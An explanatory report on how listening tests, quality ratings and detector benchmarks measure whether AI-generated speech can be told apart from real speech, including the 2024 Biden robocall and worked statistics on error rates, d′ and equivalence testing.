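# Measuring whether people and detectors can tell AI-generated speech from real speech

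## What it means to tell AI speech from real speech

AI speech is speech that a computer program generates, usually from text or from a recording of someone else talking. Call centres and navigation devices have used synthetic voices for decades, and few people mistook them for a person. These voices have steadily become more natural, and King (2026) judges in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that they are now natural enough that listeners may believe they are hearing a human.

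Researchers use several methods to test whether people and programs can tell AI speech from real speech. In listening tests, people hear clips and say which ones are real. In quality ratings, people score how natural a clip sounds. In benchmarks, programs classify clips as real or AI-generated. A good result on one of these does not imply a good result on the others, so the claim that AI speech is "indistinguishable" from real speech can mean different things depending on the test.

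Real speech here means a recording of a person speaking, with no synthesis or voice conversion. Technical papers call it bona fide speech. Fake speech means speech made by text-to-speech or voice conversion, which the papers call spoofed speech or a deepfake. The term applies whatever the motive for making the speech, so it includes the voice of a navigation device.

### How fake speech is made

In the classical text-to-speech design, which King describes as a pipeline, a front end first rewrites the written text in something closer to spoken form, so that "£1.99" becomes words. An acoustic model then predicts how those words should sound, often as a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. A waveform generator, or vocoder, turns the prediction into audio. Text leaves out most of the information about how it should be spoken. A speaker can stress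 any one of the three words in "I like apples", for example, and a system that averages over the possibilities produces a reading that no human would give. Many recent systems instead pick one plausible reading at random, which sounds more natural and makes the output less predictable. Some of these systems represent sound as a sequence of discrete units and, like chatbots, generate the units one at a time, each conditioned on those before it.

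Voice conversion takes a recording of one person speaking and changes the voice to another person's. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the standard design. One component extracts the linguistic content of the source speech and another extracts its pitch. A conversion model combines the two with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the target speaker's voice, and a vocoder produces the audio. Because the source is human speech, the result can keep the original speaker's emotion and even breathing, as Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo told the fact-checker Tuquero in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (2024).

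A voice clone is fake speech made to sound like a particular person. Voice conversion can produce one, but the common method today is text-to-speech that also takes a sample of the target's voice. The system reduces the sample to an embedding, then generates the new sentence from the embedding and the text. Engineers call the method zero-shot when the system needs no retraining for the new voice. Cloning a voice takes little recorded speech. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) used about three minutes per person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) cloned the voices of 220 people with the commercial service ElevenLabs, using only two recorded responses from each. King thinks the term "voice clone" probably comes from a project that built synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

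### What a detector does

A detector is a program that takes a clip and returns a score for how likely the clip is to be real. Developers train it on a large collection of clips labeled "real" or "fake", adjusting it until real clips tend to score higher than fake ones. Older detectors used acoustic measurements that engineers chose by hand. Current ones are mostly neural networks that learn their own cues from spectrograms or the raw waveform, including faint traces that vocoders leave in the sound. To turn the score into an answer, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the answer switches from "fake" to "real".

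*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) gave developers 18,797 real and 163,560 fake clips for training, then tested their detectors on speakers and synthesis methods absent from those clips.

That test was part of ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that has run since 2015. The organisers give research teams the same labelled clips and compare the detectors the teams build. "ASV" stands for automatic speaker verification, software that checks a person's claimed identity by voice. The organisers founded the series to protect both that software and human listeners from fake speech. Fifty-three teams took part in the fifth edition. Much of the field's shared data and vocabulary comes from the series, including the word "countermeasure" for a detector.

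### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, traced 9,581 of the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer, and fined him $6 million (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance produced the voice with ElevenLabs software for $150. The caller ID showed a number associated with a prominent local Democrat. Kramer admitted creating the calls, but a jury acquitted him of all criminal charges, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). A federal court later ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters who sued him. Insurance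 Journal (2025) reported that he would not pay the voters or the fine.

All three of those voters realised that the message did not come from Biden, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). This is only weak evidence that people who answered the call could tell the voice was fake. People who go to court over a call are not a random sample of those who received it, and the script was also suspicious, since a Democratic president was asking Democrats not to vote.

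Detectors did not settle the matter either. In March 2024 Tuquero obtained a copy of the call from the state attorney general's office and ran it through four free tools. One put the likelihood of AI generation at 69.7 percent, another labeled the call "likely human", and a third returned an error message. ElevenLabs' classifier, which estimates only whether ElevenLabs software made a clip, gave 2 percent. The security company Pindrop reported 84 percent from the same classifier, possibly on a different copy of the file. The copy matters because analysts at first had only recordings of the phone call, and Pindrop's Vijay Balasubramaniyan told reporters that this made analysis harder (Fortune, 2024).

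### What a claim of "indistinguishable" has to name

Wang and colleagues write that human listeners can no longer distinguish the best fake speech from real speech. Yet in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments and correctly identified 71.2 percent of fake clips and 64.1 percent of real ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. These claims need not conflict, because Müller's fakes came from 138 systems of very different quality. But a reader cannot tell whether they do without knowing, for each claim, who judged the clips, what question they answered, which clips they heard and under what conditions.

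Whether AI speech can be told from real speech depends partly on who or what is judging. The detector that Müller ran for reference stayed above 94.5 percent accuracy in every condition, so speech that fools many people can still be easy for a program to detect. Malinka and colleagues tested two forensic voice examiners, specialists who compare recordings for criminal cases, and compared them with 82 untrained listeners. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses fakes or labels real speech as fake. On recordings that ElevenLabs had generated in full, the examiners scored 0.79 and the untrained listeners 0.48. But on recordings in which an older system, YourTTS, had generated only one sentence in four, the examiners scored 0.68 and the untrained listeners 0.90. Two examiners are too few to show what experts in general can do, but their results show that it isn't safe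 to assume an expert would notice a fake.

Results depend on the question asked as much as on who or what is judging. Barrington and colleagues played one group of listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. Listeners answered "same person" for about 80 percent of the pairs that combined a real speaker with that speaker's clone, but rarely for pairs of different people with similar voices. A separate group heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. This group correctly identified 60.8 percent of the clones. So a clone can sound like a particular person and still be recognised fairly often as AI-generated.

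Forensic examiners also usually report a measure that was not designed to test whether a human produced the speech. This measure, the likelihood ratio, expresses how much better the evidence fits "same speaker" than "different speakers". In the study by Malinka and colleagues, one examiner analyzed Czech recordings with the usual tools. The real recordings received ratios from 3.1 to 388. Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones received ratios within that range, 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner's final conclusion did not flag either as synthetic, even though the instructions had said to consider the possibility.

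Asking how natural a clip sounds can give yet another result. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) had 47 people mark the parts of each utterance they suspected of being synthetic. The participants did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech, but their ratings of qualities such as mechanicalness and expressiveness differed between real and synthetic utterances.

The choice of synthesis system alone can change a result substantially. The two forensic examiners caught 94 percent of the fully synthetic English sentences from YourTTS and 65 percent of those from ElevenLabs. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners judged longer clips more accurately, but their clips averaged about five seconds, while the Biden robocall lasted 40 seconds. Their result is therefore little direct evidence of how well people would judge a call of that length. Most listeners also already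 know Biden's voice, which further limits the comparison.

Listening conditions are easy to overlook because they stay fixed in a laboratory. A phone line strips detail from the sound, and researchers at Lancaster University are testing whether that hides the flaws in fake speech. Their design in *Speech editions* crosses three levels of line quality with three levels of voice quality. Being able to replay the speech also matters, and Lyu pointed out to Tuquero that a person who answers a call may never get a recording to check.

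Whether listeners have been warned also matters. Almost every listening test tells people that some of the clips are fake, but people get no such warning on a phone call. Prudký, Firc and Malinka (2023), in *Assessing the Human Ability to Recognize Synthetic Speech in Ordinary Conversation*, slipped a fake voice message into an exchange with people who believed they were testing how user-friendly voice messages are. Nobody reacted to it. After learning the purpose of the experiment, 83.9 percent correctly identified the fake message.

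### The two kinds of error

A person or detector deciding whether a clip is real or fake can make two kinds of error. A miss is calling a fake clip real, and a false alarm is calling a real clip fake. In the invented example below, a listener hears 200 clips, of which 80 are fake and 120 are real.

| | Listener answers "fake" | Listener answers "real" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clip is fake** | 60 correct | 20 misses | 80 |
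| **Clip is real** | 12 false alarms | 108 correct | 120 |

Each rate uses its own row. The miss rate is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent, and the false alarm rate is 12 out of 120, or 10 percent. Overall accuracy is 168 out of 200, or 84 percent, but the other two rates can't be worked out from that number alone.

The loss can be serious. In the Czech listening task that Malinka and colleagues set, one examiner judged all 16 real sentences correctly but caught only 4 of 16 from full ElevenLabs fakes. The other caught all 16 fakes but called 11 of the 16 real sentences fake. Calculated from those counts, their accuracies are 62.5 and 65.6 percent, almost the same. In a courtroom the two would be dangerous in opposite ways, one by letting a forged confession through and the other by discrediting a genuine one. (Neither examiner was confident in these wrong answers, and the task did not allow them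 to abstain.)

The rate for one type of error alone is no better. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) report in *Warning* that their 529 listeners spotted 73 percent of the fakes, a miss rate of 27 percent. A listener who answered "fake" to every clip would spot 100 percent, but would also label all the real speech as fake. Detectors face the same trade-off, because raising the threshold score that a clip needs to pass as real catches more fakes but also rejects more real speech. King considers it a fundamental difficulty that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

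ASVspoof treats real speech as what a detector should accept, so Wang and colleagues call it a "miss" when a detector rejects real speech and a "false alarm" when it accepts fake speech. This report uses the two terms the opposite way, which can confuse anyone who reads the original papers. By Wang and colleagues' definitions, the listener in the table has a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 25 percent.

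Listening studies also differ in how they use these terms. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a small study of scam calls, a false alarm is a human clip labelled as AI, as it is here. Barrington and colleagues don't use "false alarm" or "miss". They report the share of correct answers, which was 67.4 percent for real voices and 60.8 percent for clones. Subtracting each from 100 gives a false alarm rate of 32.6 percent and a miss rate of 39.2 percent. The equal error rate, long the standard summary figure for detectors, is the same whichever error is called a false alarm, because it is measured at the threshold where the two error rates are equal.

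## Equal error rate, sensitivity and bias

A detector has a different pair of error rates at each threshold. The equal error rate (EER) reduces these pairs to one number. This invented example shows how, using twenty clips scored from 0 to 100.

- Real clips: 38, 47, 58, 66, 70, 79, 83, 88, 92, 97
- Fake clips: 4, 9, 15, 22, 28, 35, 41, 52, 63, 74

Four of the fakes score higher than the lowest real clip, so no threshold can separate the groups completely. Moving the threshold up through the clips gives these results:

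| Threshold | Fakes called real | Miss rate | Real clips called fake | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 25 | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 37 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 45 | 3 | 30% | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 3 | 30% | 2 | 20% |
| **55** | **2** | **20%** | **2** | **20%** |
| 65 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| 75 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | 0% | 8 | 80% |

The two error rates meet at a threshold of 55, where the detector passes two of the ten fakes and rejects two of the ten real clips, so its EER is 20 percent. Any other threshold between 52 and 58 gives the same result. A detector that guesses has an EER of 50 percent, and one that separates the groups perfectly has an EER of 0. In a real test the two rates can cross without being equal at any threshold, and software then interpolates between neighbouring thresholds.

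The EER depends only on how the scores order the clips. If the developer doubled every score, or squeezed them all into the range from 0 to 1, the order would stay the same and so would the EER. This makes detectors easier to compare, because different teams put their scores on different scales.

The mix of real and fake clips doesn't matter either, since each rate is a share of its own group. Overall accuracy does depend on the mix. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, object to using the total error rate because figures from test sets with different proportions of real and fake clips are not comparable. The main test set of ASVspoof 5 contains 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes, so a program that called every clip fake would be 79.6 percent accurate.

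### The ROC curve

Plotting the table gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis is the false alarm rate, and the vertical axis is the hit rate, which is the share of fakes the detector catches, or 100 percent minus the miss rate. A threshold of 37 gives a point at 0 percent false alarms and 60 percent hits, a threshold of 55 gives 20 percent and 80 percent, and a threshold of 75 gives 50 percent and 100 percent. The curve of a detector that guesses follows the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, since it flags real and fake clips equally often. Better detectors have curves that bend further toward the top left.

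The area under the curve is another one-number summary, equal to 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It can be calculated without drawing the curve. Ten real and ten fake clips make 100 real-fake pairs, and the area is the share of pairs in which the real clip has the higher score. The fake that scored 41 outscores one real clip, the 52 outscores two, the 63 outscores three and the 74 outscores five. So 11 pairs are in the wrong order, and the area is 0.89.

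Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the area under the ROC curve equals the share of correct answers a listener would give when played pairs of clips, one real and one fake, and asked which is which. This test needs no threshold, because the listener only compares the two clips.

### Sensitivity and bias

Most listening tests play one clip at a time and ask whether it is "real" or "fake". Each listener's answers therefore give only one point on that listener's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. One listener may catch more fakes than another because they are better at telling fake speech from real, or only because they answer "fake" more readily.

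Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 book, separates these explanations. In *Detection Theory*, Macmillan, Creelman and Hautus present it as a tool for data "where choices must be made and performance is not perfect". In 1949, for example, the president of the Radiological Society of North America remarked that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because the radiologists had different response biases, meaning that some needed less evidence than others before they reported a disease.

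Applied to speech, the theory assumes that each clip gives the listener a weaker or stronger impression of fakeness. Impressions from real speech form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and those from fake speech form a second bell curve with the same width but a higher centre. The listener answers "fake" whenever an impression is stronger than a personal cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A more suspicious listener has a lower criterion, which raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate but does not change d′.

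Both quantities follow from the two observed rates. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the centre of the real curve at 0, the centre of the fake curve at d′ and the criterion at k. The share of real clips above k is the false alarm rate, so z(false alarm rate) = −k. The share of fakes above k is the hit rate, so z(hit rate) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

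d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Bias, written c, is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the curves, or k − d′/2. In terms of the two rates this becomes:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

When fakes are the signal, a positive c means the listener leans toward answering "real", and a negative c means the listener leans toward "fake". The listener in the earlier table of 200 clips caught 75 percent of the fakes and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the real clips. Since z(75%) is 0.67 and z(10%) is −1.28, d′ is 1.96 and c is 0.30, which indicates a mild leaning toward "real".

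Accuracy cannot stand in for either number. Here are three invented listeners who each judge 100 fake and 100 real clips:

| Listener | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| B | 52 | 2 | 75% | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| C | 98 | 48 | 75% | 2.10 | −1.00 |

Listeners B and C hear the difference much better than A does. They lose this advantage because B hardly ever answers "fake" and C answers it far too often. With a criterion at the midpoint, either of them would be right about 85 percent of the time. Ear training might help A, but B and C mainly need to change how often they answer "fake".

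The two forensic examiners in the Czech listening task by Malinka and colleagues are a real example. One missed 12 of the 16 fakes and the other rejected 11 of the 16 real sentences, but neither made any errors of the opposite kind. The formulas fail on such counts, because z is infinite at 0 and at 100 percent. A common remedy, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, is to add half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts and one clip to each total. Calculated that way, the examiners have sensitivities of 1.26 and 1.43 and biases of 1.26 and −1.17. Their ears were about equally good, as far as 16 clips of each kind can show, and nearly all the difference lay in their readiness to answer "fake". (Another common correction gives sensitivities of 1.19 and 1.37, so the second decimal means little.)

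In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity and bias in larger groups. Fifty people heard 40 human voices mixed with 40 generic ElevenLabs voices that imitated nobody in particular. Another fifty heard the same human recordings mixed with clones of those speakers. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones. Both groups leaned toward answering "human". Lavan and colleagues treat the human voice as the signal, so they report this bias (c) as −0.38 for the first group and −0.29 for the second. Treating fakes as the signal would change c to 0.38 and 0.29 but leave d′ the same.

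The researchers calculated d′ for each listener and then averaged the results. The first group labelled 81 percent of the human voices and 41 percent of the generic ones as human. Putting those two averages straight into the formula gives a d′ of only 1.11. A d′ calculated from a study's overall percentages usually comes out somewhat low, because combining answers from people who differ in sensitivity and criterion spreads out the two curves.

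### Listeners and detectors on one scale

The same theory works for a detector, with its scores in place of the listener's impressions. If the scores of real and fake clips form two bell curves of equal width, d′ determines both the EER and the area under the ROC curve.

By symmetry, the two error rates are equal when the threshold is halfway between the two centres. Each centre is then d′/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so the share of each curve on the wrong side, which is the EER, is Φ(−d′/2). Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve back into a share. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derive this result for programs that judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker.

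The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen real clip scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. The real clip's score minus the fake's is normally distributed with mean d′. The two scores are independent and each has variance 1, so the difference has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The area is therefore Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | EER = Φ(−d′/2) | Area = Φ(d′/√2) |
|---|---|---|
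| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.998 |

The EER on the twenty clips at the start of this section was 20 percent. That corresponds to a d′ of 1.68, which predicts an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. Counting pairs gave an area of 0.89.

Published results can be put on the same scale. After ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues reran four of the leading detectors on 3,000 real and 3,000 fake clips from the challenge. The lowest EER was 3.30 percent, which the formula converts to a d′ of 3.68. The listeners in the study by Lavan and colleagues would have EERs of about 26 percent on the generic voices and 48 percent on the clones. This isn't a fair comparison of detectors with listeners, because almost all the fakes the listeners heard were ElevenLabs voices, and the detectors' test included none.

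The conversion fails when the distributions are not normal or not equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful assumption. A real-or-fake test cannot check it, because the test gives only one point on the ROC curve and many different ROC curves pass through that point. Asking listeners how sure they are gives more points, because each level of confidence acts as a separate criterion. If the distributions are normal, these points should lie on a straight line when both axes are in z units, and Swets notes that d′ implies a slope of exactly 1.

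Suppose instead that impressions of fake speech vary twice as much as impressions of real speech, which is plausible when the fakes come from many synthesis systems. Suppose also that the centre of the fake curve is two of the real curve's standard deviations above the centre of the real curve. A listener who calls half of the real clips fake will catch 84 percent of the fakes, and the formula gives a d′ of 1.0. If the same listener becomes more cautious and calls only 2.3 percent of the real clips fake, the hit rate drops to 50 percent and the formula gives a d′ of 2.0, even though the listener's ability to hear the difference has not changed.

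How often this happens with detectors has to be measured. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer write that real data do not generally show equal widths, but across 25 test conditions in their own experiment, the slope had an average magnitude of 0.99, very close to the 1 that equal widths would produce. Their program compared speakers rather than detecting fakes, so the result may not hold for deepfake detectors. Scores that bunch up near 0 and 1 are not a problem in themselves, because the EER and the area depend only on the order of the scores. The formulas hold as long as some stretching of the scale would turn both groups into bell curves of equal width. If no stretching would do that, the EER and the area are still correct counts of errors and pairs, and only the conversion to d′ is wrong.

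### What the EER is good for and what it leaves out

The main argument for the EER is that researchers can use it to compare detectors without guessing how they will be used. Measures that weight errors by severity require a weight for each kind of error and an assumption about how common fakes are. Kinnunen and colleagues generally prefer to make such assumptions explicit, but they concede that the choices can be difficult or feel arbitrary, and they see the appeal of avoiding them.

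The EER is also an upper limit on the overall error rate at the best threshold, as Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) show in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* At the EER threshold, the invented detector misclassifies 20 percent of the fakes and 20 percent of the real clips, so it misclassifies 20 percent of any mixture of the two. Someone who knows the mixture and the score distributions can choose the threshold with the lowest overall error rate, which is therefore at most 20 percent.

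Wang and colleagues also point out that developers can often fix a badly placed threshold with a simple adjustment of the scores, but may need to redesign a detector that can't separate real from fake speech. A measure that penalized both faults equally could lead researchers to discard a promising detector. Wang and colleagues accept the EER for pilot studies that test whether a detector can tell real and fake speech apart.

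They object to the EER as a guide to deployed detectors because finding its threshold requires the correct answers, which are not available in use. Suppose a different microphone adds 30 points to every score in the invented example. The order of the clips does not change, so the EER is still 20 percent, but a user who keeps the old threshold of 55 will now miss 60 percent of the fakes. Brümmer and colleagues found a similar problem in a speaker recognition program. Its EER on one set of very clean recordings was about 0.1 percent, but with thresholds set in advance it could make more errors than a user who always gave the more common answer.

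The EER also gives misses and false alarms equal weight, although few users would. A bank that screens thousands of genuine customers may tolerate very few false alarms, and needs to know how many fakes a detector catches at that low false-alarm rate. Two detectors with the same EER can differ widely on this. Suppose one detector's real and fake scores have equal spread and a d′ of 2, while another's fake scores spread twice as widely as its real ones and are centred 3 standard deviations of the real scores away. Both have an EER of 15.9 percent, but when set to reject only 1 percent of real speech, the first catches 37 percent of the fakes and the second 63 percent. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues ranked stand-alone detectors by a measure that weights each type of error separately, and kept the EER as a secondary figure.

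Any measure that pools all fakes can also hide a detector's failure on one synthesis system. Suppose a test has equal numbers of clips from 20 systems. The detector scores the clips from 19 of them below every real clip, but gives clips from the last system the same spread of scores as real speech. A threshold that rejects 4.8 percent of real clips passes 95.2 percent of that system's clips. Those clips are a twentieth of the fakes, so the miss rate over all fakes is also 4.8 percent, and that is the EER. It looks low, but attackers choose their tools, and one who has found the last system will almost always succeed.

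Real detectors are uneven in this way. In ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of the top three systems in one part of the challenge could reverse from one attack to another.

A separate EER for each system or test set would reveal the weak spots, but it would overstate performance in another way, because each EER is calculated at its own ideal threshold. Wang and colleagues also tested their own detector on 14 collections of speech. With one version of its training, the separate EERs ranged from 1.46 to 25.59 percent and averaged 11.74 percent. With all the clips pooled, the EER was 15.20 percent. Part of the increase may come from the larger collections counting for more, but the pooled EER also uses a single threshold for all 14 collections, as a detector in use would. The most informative report fixes one threshold and gives the miss rate for each synthesis system and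 the false alarm rate for real speech.

### Sampling error

Any error rate from a test is an estimate. Two misses in ten fakes make a miss rate of 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. With 3,000 clips of each kind, a rate near 3.3 percent is uncertain by about 0.6 percentage points either way. Two of the detectors that Wang and colleagues reran on the ASVspoof 5 clips had EERs of 3.30 and 3.37 percent. That difference is about two clips in 3,000, far too few to show which detector is better.

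People are most likely to be overconfident in a test result when there were no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest error rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, this rate is about 3/n. Catching 100 fakes out of 100 therefore shows only that a detector's miss rate is below about 3 percent, and it would take 3,000 straight successes to show a rate below 0.1 percent. For small tests, the rule gives a limit that is slightly too high. At a threshold of 75, the invented detector caught all ten fakes, for which the rule gives a limit of 30 percent and the exact calculation gives 26 percent.

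The same caution applies when listeners seem unable to hear any difference. Lavan and colleagues concluded that their listeners had no sensitivity to voice clones because the average d′ of 0.10 was not significantly above zero. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from their figures, runs from about −0.02 to 0.22. The upper end would mean 54 percent correct for an unbiased listener, slightly better than guessing. When they tested fifty new listeners on a mix of human, cloned and generic voices, the average d′ for clones was 0.13, which was significantly above zero.

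All these calculations assume independent trials, which speech tests rarely provide. Clips by one speaker resemble each other, and so do clips from one synthesis system. The main ASVspoof 5 test set has more than 680,000 clips, enough to reduce the sampling error of a simple rate to almost zero, but its fakes come from only 16 attacks. For predicting how a detector will handle the next synthesis system, the sample size is closer to 16. Even if a detector beat all 16 attacks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of systems that would defeat it would be about 17 percent. That limit assumes that the organisers drew the 16 at random from all the systems an attacker might use.

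## Quality ratings and claims of human-level speech

Developers who announce "human parity" or "human-level" speech have often asked listeners how good it sounds and compared the scores with those for real speech, without measuring how many listeners mistake it for a recording of a person. A small gap in these scores is good evidence about quality but much weaker evidence that nobody could tell the two apart.

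### Mean opinion scores and comparative scores

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Each listener hears one clip at a time and rates its quality or naturalness. The score gives a rough idea of how good a voice sounded to the people in that test, but it is poor at separating good voices from very good ones, because listeners rate both near the top of the scale and disagree about what deserves a 4.

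For a comparative mean opinion score (CMOS), listeners hear two versions of the same sentence and score one against the other, usually from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Differences in how strictly listeners rate affect the score less, because each listener judges both versions. In a simpler preference test, listeners only choose the better clip, and the result is a win rate, where 50 percent is a tie. In the comparisons with real speech below, a negative score means listeners preferred the real recording.

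The wording of the question also affects what a score means. *TTSDS2* (2025) told listeners that naturalness includes whether the speech seems to come from a person and not a computer. Other tests leave listeners to decide what "natural" means. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues call the concept underspecified and note that researchers often report "naturalness" when their question used different words.

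### Claims of parity

Google's Tacotron 2 was an early system whose ratings came close to those of real speech. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, had at least eight people rate each of 100 test sentences. The synthetic versions averaged 4.53 and the professional recordings 4.58, which the researchers called comparable. The gap is 0.06 points, give or take 0.08 based on their confidence intervals, so these ratings alone could not show which was better. But the researchers also collected 800 side-by-side ratings, which averaged −0.27, give or take 0.16, meaning that listeners preferred the real speech. The main reason was that Tacotron 2 occasionally mispronounced a word.

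Five years later, a Microsoft team proposed a definition of human-level quality in *NaturalSpeech* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022). A system meets it on a test set if its quality scores show no statistically significant difference from those of the matching recordings. The team required side-by-side comparisons because they found the MOS too insensitive. VITS, an older system, had a MOS of 4.49 against 4.52 for real speech, with a p-value of 0.24. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no true difference. In the side-by-side test, VITS scored −0.19, with a p-value of 0.0003.

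NaturalSpeech scored −0.01, with a p-value of 0.69, when 20 judges compared it with real recordings on 50 sentences. All the sentences came from LJSpeech, a collection of recordings by a single English speaker. Judges could exclude real recordings with a strange rhythm. Without that exclusion, NaturalSpeech scored +0.09, meaning that listeners slightly preferred it to the real speech.

The claim for Microsoft's VALL-E 2 was more ambitious, because it clones voices it was not trained on. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) defined human parity as scoring above real recordings on naturalness, similarity to the speaker, and how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe the words. Twenty people rated the speech. On 40 speakers from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, VALL-E 2 scored +0.033 for naturalness relative to real recordings. On 60 speakers from VCTK, which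 has a wider range of accents, it scored +0.207 when given three seconds of the target's voice to copy.

Chen and colleagues give no confidence interval or significance test for these naturalness scores. A system as good as real speech would score above zero about half the time by chance, and a slightly worse one sometimes would too. On VCTK, VALL-E 2's predecessor also scored above the real recordings for naturalness, so those recordings may have been easy to outscore. VALL-E 2 did less well on similarity. With a ten-second sample, its best version scored 4.26 out of 5, while real recordings of the same speakers scored 4.74.

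Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* makes one of the strongest claims among newer announcements. It describes the model's speech as "indistinguishable from recordings of the same voice" in speaker similarity tests. These tests measure whether two clips sound like the same person. Barrington and colleagues found that a clone can do well on such a test and still sound AI-generated to many listeners.

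Mistral AI wrote in its announcement, *Voxtral TTS*, that its model gives companies speech that "passes the human test". The voice-cloning test in the accompanying paper, *Voxtral TTS* (2026), compared the model with a competitor, ElevenLabs Flash v2.5. Listeners preferred Voxtral 68.4 percent of the time overall, but 49.4 percent in Dutch. Comparing two synthetic voices can help a customer choose between them, but it doesn't measure how close either is to human speech.

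Researchers also use "indistinguishable" loosely. Sun and colleagues apply it to AI voices in general, although their survey cites a study by Mai and colleagues in which listeners spotted most of the fakes.

### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test is too small. Suppose listeners compare real and fake versions of 20 sentences on the scale from −3 to +3, and the researchers average the scores for each sentence. Suppose also that the true average over all possible sentences is −0.20 and the sentence scores have a standard deviation of 0.60.

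The standard error of the average is 0.60/√20, or 0.134. If the test gives an average of −0.18, the p-value is 0.20, and under a rule like the one for NaturalSpeech the developer could announce human-level quality. Yet the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.46 to 0.10, so listeners might prefer real speech by almost half a point. If the developer repeated the test many times with new sentences, only about 29 percent of the tests would detect the true difference. A developer who runs a small test therefore has a better chance of being able to claim parity than one who runs a large test.

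An equivalence test removes this advantage by making the developer prove that the difference is small. Before collecting any ratings, the developer chooses a margin m, the largest average difference that would be too small to matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests. One tests whether the true difference is above −m, and the other whether it is below +m. With d for the observed average and SE for its standard error, the two statistics are:

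t₁ = (d + m) / SE

t₂ = (m − d) / SE

Both must exceed the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which is 1.73 for 20 sentences and 1.65 for 200. With a margin of 0.15, the 20-sentence test gives a t₁ of −0.22 and a t₂ of 2.46. It fails the first test, so the developer cannot claim equivalence. An easier way to get the same answer is to see whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. (The interval is 90 percent because each of the two tests allows a 5 percent error.)

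The table adds two larger invented tests, one of the same system and one of a better system, with the same spread of scores.

| Test | Average score | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within ±0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, 20 sentences | −0.18 | 0.20 | −0.41 to 0.05 | Not shown |
| First system, 200 sentences | −0.20 | below 0.001 | −0.27 to −0.13 | Not shown |
| Better system, 200 sentences | −0.03 | 0.48 | −0.10 to 0.04 | Yes |

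The first and third tests both show "no significant difference", but only the third supports a claim of near-equality. Such claims need a lot of data. Even a system exactly as good as real speech would need about 140 sentences for an 80 percent chance of passing with this margin.

Developers have to set the margin before they see the result, because researchers disagree about what counts as a small gap. Shen and colleagues described their gap of 0.27 as a small preference, while Tan and colleagues described gaps of 0.19 to 0.30 as large. A developer who chose the margin afterward could call almost any result equivalent.

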